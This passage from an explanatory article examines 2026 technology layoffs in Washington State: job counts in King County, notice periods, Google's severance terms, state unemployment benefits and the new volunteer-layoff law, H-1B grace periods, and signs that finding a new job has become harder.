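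King County had only 800 fewer information jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier. If technology companies had cut 10,506 jobs in a year and hired nobody, the sector would have shrunk by about 6%. In the last three months of 2025, information was among the sectors that added the most jobs, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Washington Labor Market Update* (2026).

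The main explanation is that companies are still hiring while they lay people off. Amazon had more job openings in Washington than any other company in the spring of 2026, despite its cuts in January. Differences in the data also matter, because some people counted in layoff notices find other jobs at the same company, some cuts had not taken effect by July, and some technology workers are employed in other sectors.

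Simon thinks slower hiring has changed the technology workforce more than layoffs have. She said layoffs affect a tiny fraction of workers, while the hiring rate "just keeps ticking down". Vance-Sherman similarly says that new hires now roughly match departures, when they used to exceed them. Workers laid off in 2019 could apply for newly created jobs at expanding companies, but those laid off in 2026 more often have to wait for someone else to leave.

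### Has hiring elsewhere made up for the losses?

Other sectors in King County added more jobs than the information sector lost, and the county gained 6,700 jobs overall in the year to July 2026. Statewide, gains and losses nearly balanced. The state has more than three million jobs, and the total fell by 1,200 in the year to June, according to the Washington Employment Security Department (2026).

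The new jobs are mostly in other kinds of work. In the year to January 2026, Washington added 14,900 jobs in health care and 9,000 in transport and warehousing, according to state figures reported by Axios (2026). Manufacturing lost 4,800 jobs and retail lost 4,100. A laid-off software engineer would need years of training to become a nurse, and could probably start warehouse work quickly but for much less pay.

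The average salary in the state's information sector was $290,455 in 2025, about three times the average of $96,434 for all jobs. At those rates, it would take about 43,700 jobs at the overall average salary to replace the pay from the 14,500 information jobs lost since 2022. But the sector's average is probably well above what a typical worker in it earns, because large share awards to senior staff pull it up.

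When laid-off workers spend less, restaurants, shops and other businesses can also cut jobs. Each technology job supports an estimated three others in the state, according to a study commissioned by the Washington Technology Industry Association, which has an interest in a high figure. Google's cut of 52 jobs probably eliminated fewer than the 156 others this estimate implies, because many of the workers will find new jobs and can spend their savings or severance pay in the meantime.

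Washington's unemployment rate was 5.2% in April, May and June 2026, then fell for three months to reach 4.8% in September, according to Seattle DJC's *State jobless rate dips to 4.8%* (2026). Clarridge reports that July unemployment was higher in King County, where most of the technology jobs are, than in the state as a whole (4.9% versus 4.5%). Clarridge's state rate is probably lower than the DJC's figures because it isn't adjusted for seasonal work, not because unemployment suddenly improved.

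### From the notice to the last day

Suppose that an engineer in Kirkland learned of the layoff on 8 July and left on 6 September, after 60 days on full pay.

This arrangement is fairly standard. Meta told its Washington staff on 20 May that they would leave on 22 July, 63 days later. Amazon was more generous in its August cuts, giving people 90 days and letting them apply for internal transfers. Its first departures were on 1 October, so if the 90 days ran up to each person's last day, Amazon told the first group in early July, about eight weeks before the cuts became news.

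An internal transfer is the simplest option for an affected worker because it avoids unemployment. Google has allowed this at least once before. When it cut more than 100 design and research jobs in its Cloud business in 2025, it gave some of the affected staff until early December to find another role in the company, according to Particle.news' *Google Cloud Cuts Over 100 Design and UX Jobs*. It is not known whether the 52 people in Washington had the same option, or how many open posts would have suited them.

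Washington law doesn't require employers to pay severance, and Google's terms for the August cut are not public. In January 2023, Sundar Pichai promised laid-off US employees 16 weeks' salary plus two weeks for every additional year at Google. An engineer with five years' service would have received about half a year's salary. Google may have changed its terms since then, but it would still have a reason to offer severance, because employers usually ask people to give up legal claims in return.

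### Unemployment benefits

After the last day, the engineer can claim unemployment benefits from the state. Washington requires at least 680 hours of work in a set 12-month period before the claim, which any full-time employee with a year's service should easily meet. Claimants must also look for work each week. The first week is unpaid, and the state then pays benefits for up to 26 weeks.

The weekly amount is 3.85% of the claimant's average earnings in the two best-paid quarters of that 12-month period, up to 63% of the state's average weekly wage. Based on the 2025 average wage of $96,434 a year, the maximum is roughly $1,170 a week, or about $30,400 over 26 weeks. Someone on a steady salary reaches the maximum at a little over $120,000 a year.

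Most Google engineers would therefore get the maximum. For the mechatronics job Google advertised in 2025, it would replace 48% of base salary at the bottom of the range and 34% at the top, not counting shares or bonus. It would replace about a fifth of the information sector's average pay.

If the engineer who left on 6 September found no work at all, the benefits would run out around March 2027.

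### People who volunteer for a layoff

Until June 2026, people who volunteered to leave risked losing their unemployment benefits, because the state could treat them as having quit. A new law, House Bill 2264, changed this for jobs that end on or after 14 June. Seyfarth explains that a volunteer now qualifies if three conditions are met:

- The employer announces in writing that it plans a layoff and invites employees to volunteer.
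- The employee offers to be included.
- The employer ends the person's job as part of that layoff.

The employer can let volunteers change their minds before they leave without affecting anyone's right to benefits.

The law does not cover an ordinary offer of money to retire or leave early, and Google's voluntary exit programme isn't necessarily part of an announced layoff. Someone in Washington who accepted such an offer might therefore be unable to claim benefits worth up to $30,400 that a laid-off colleague could claim. The severance pay could still make the offer worthwhile, especially for people with long service. Google could also make a future offer meet the law's conditions by announcing a layoff first and then asking for volunteers.

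None of this should affect the 52 people in the August notice if Google itself chose them for layoff. They would qualify for unemployment benefits under the ordinary rules for people who lose a job through no fault of their own.

### Workers on visas

Finding new work is more urgent for laid-off workers whose right to stay in the United States depends on their job. The most common visa of this kind in the technology industry is the H-1B, which lets employers hire foreign workers for jobs that normally require a degree. When the job ends, federal rules generally give the worker up to 60 days to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country. The period is shorter if their permitted stay ends sooner.

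The same 60-day limit applies to some other work visas, including the O-1, which is for people with exceptional ability in their field. At least one person who lost a job in Google's 2025 Cloud cuts was on an O-1 and mentioned the deadline, according to Particle.news.

The time limit normally starts after the last day of paid employment, not on the day the worker hears the news. The Kirkland engineer who heard on 8 July and left on 6 September would have had until 5 November, 120 days after hearing. Workers who left on 4 October, the last date in the August notice, had until 3 December. If a company ended jobs immediately and paid a lump sum, workers would have only half as long, even if the money were the same.

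A new employer has to file a petition with the immigration authorities within the 60 days. An H-1B holder can usually start the new job once the employer files it, without waiting for approval. But the employer must first choose a candidate and prepare the paperwork, and large companies often spend several weeks on interviews alone. In practice, a worker on a visa needs to start looking during the notice period and may have to accept the first reasonable offer.

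The state notice doesn't include workers' immigration status, and Google has not said how many of the 52 were on visas.

### Finding another job

State data on job adverts and unemployment claims are the clearest sign of how hard the search has become. In King County, which includes Seattle, online adverts for computer and mathematical jobs fell 44% between September 2022 and September 2026. Over the same period, the number of people in those occupations claiming state unemployment insurance rose from 900 to 3,747. By September 2026, there were about seven times as many claimants per advert as four years earlier.

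This comparison probably exaggerates the long-term change, because companies were still hiring heavily for much of 2022. It also leaves out many of the people competing for jobs, including applicants who are already employed and new graduates, who often haven't worked enough to claim benefits. But in other state figures, computer workers' share of weekly unemployment claims has also risen, from 2.3% in January 2022 to between 6% and 10% since 2023.

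Google's cut added little to this. If all 52 people had been computer workers in King County and had claimed benefits, they would have made up just over 1% of the 3,747. Their larger problem was competition from the thousands of people who had lost jobs at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the same area that year, many with similar skills. Having Google on a CV probably helps, but some of those competitors had worked for equally well-known companies.

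There is much less evidence on how long laid-off technology workers in Washington take to find jobs, or what their new jobs pay. The state's figures are counts at particular dates and don't follow individuals, so a rise in claimants could mean that more people are losing jobs, that each search takes longer, or both.

Individual accounts suggest that some job searches are long and end in less secure work. Christina Diaz, who had lost technology jobs in two layoffs, told KUOW she applied for around 300 jobs and collected tickets at a Seattle stadium before getting a contract position. Contract jobs end on a set date and often don't include the stock that makes up much of the pay at large technology companies. But reporters writing about a difficult job market look for people who have struggled, so Diaz's search may have been harder than most.
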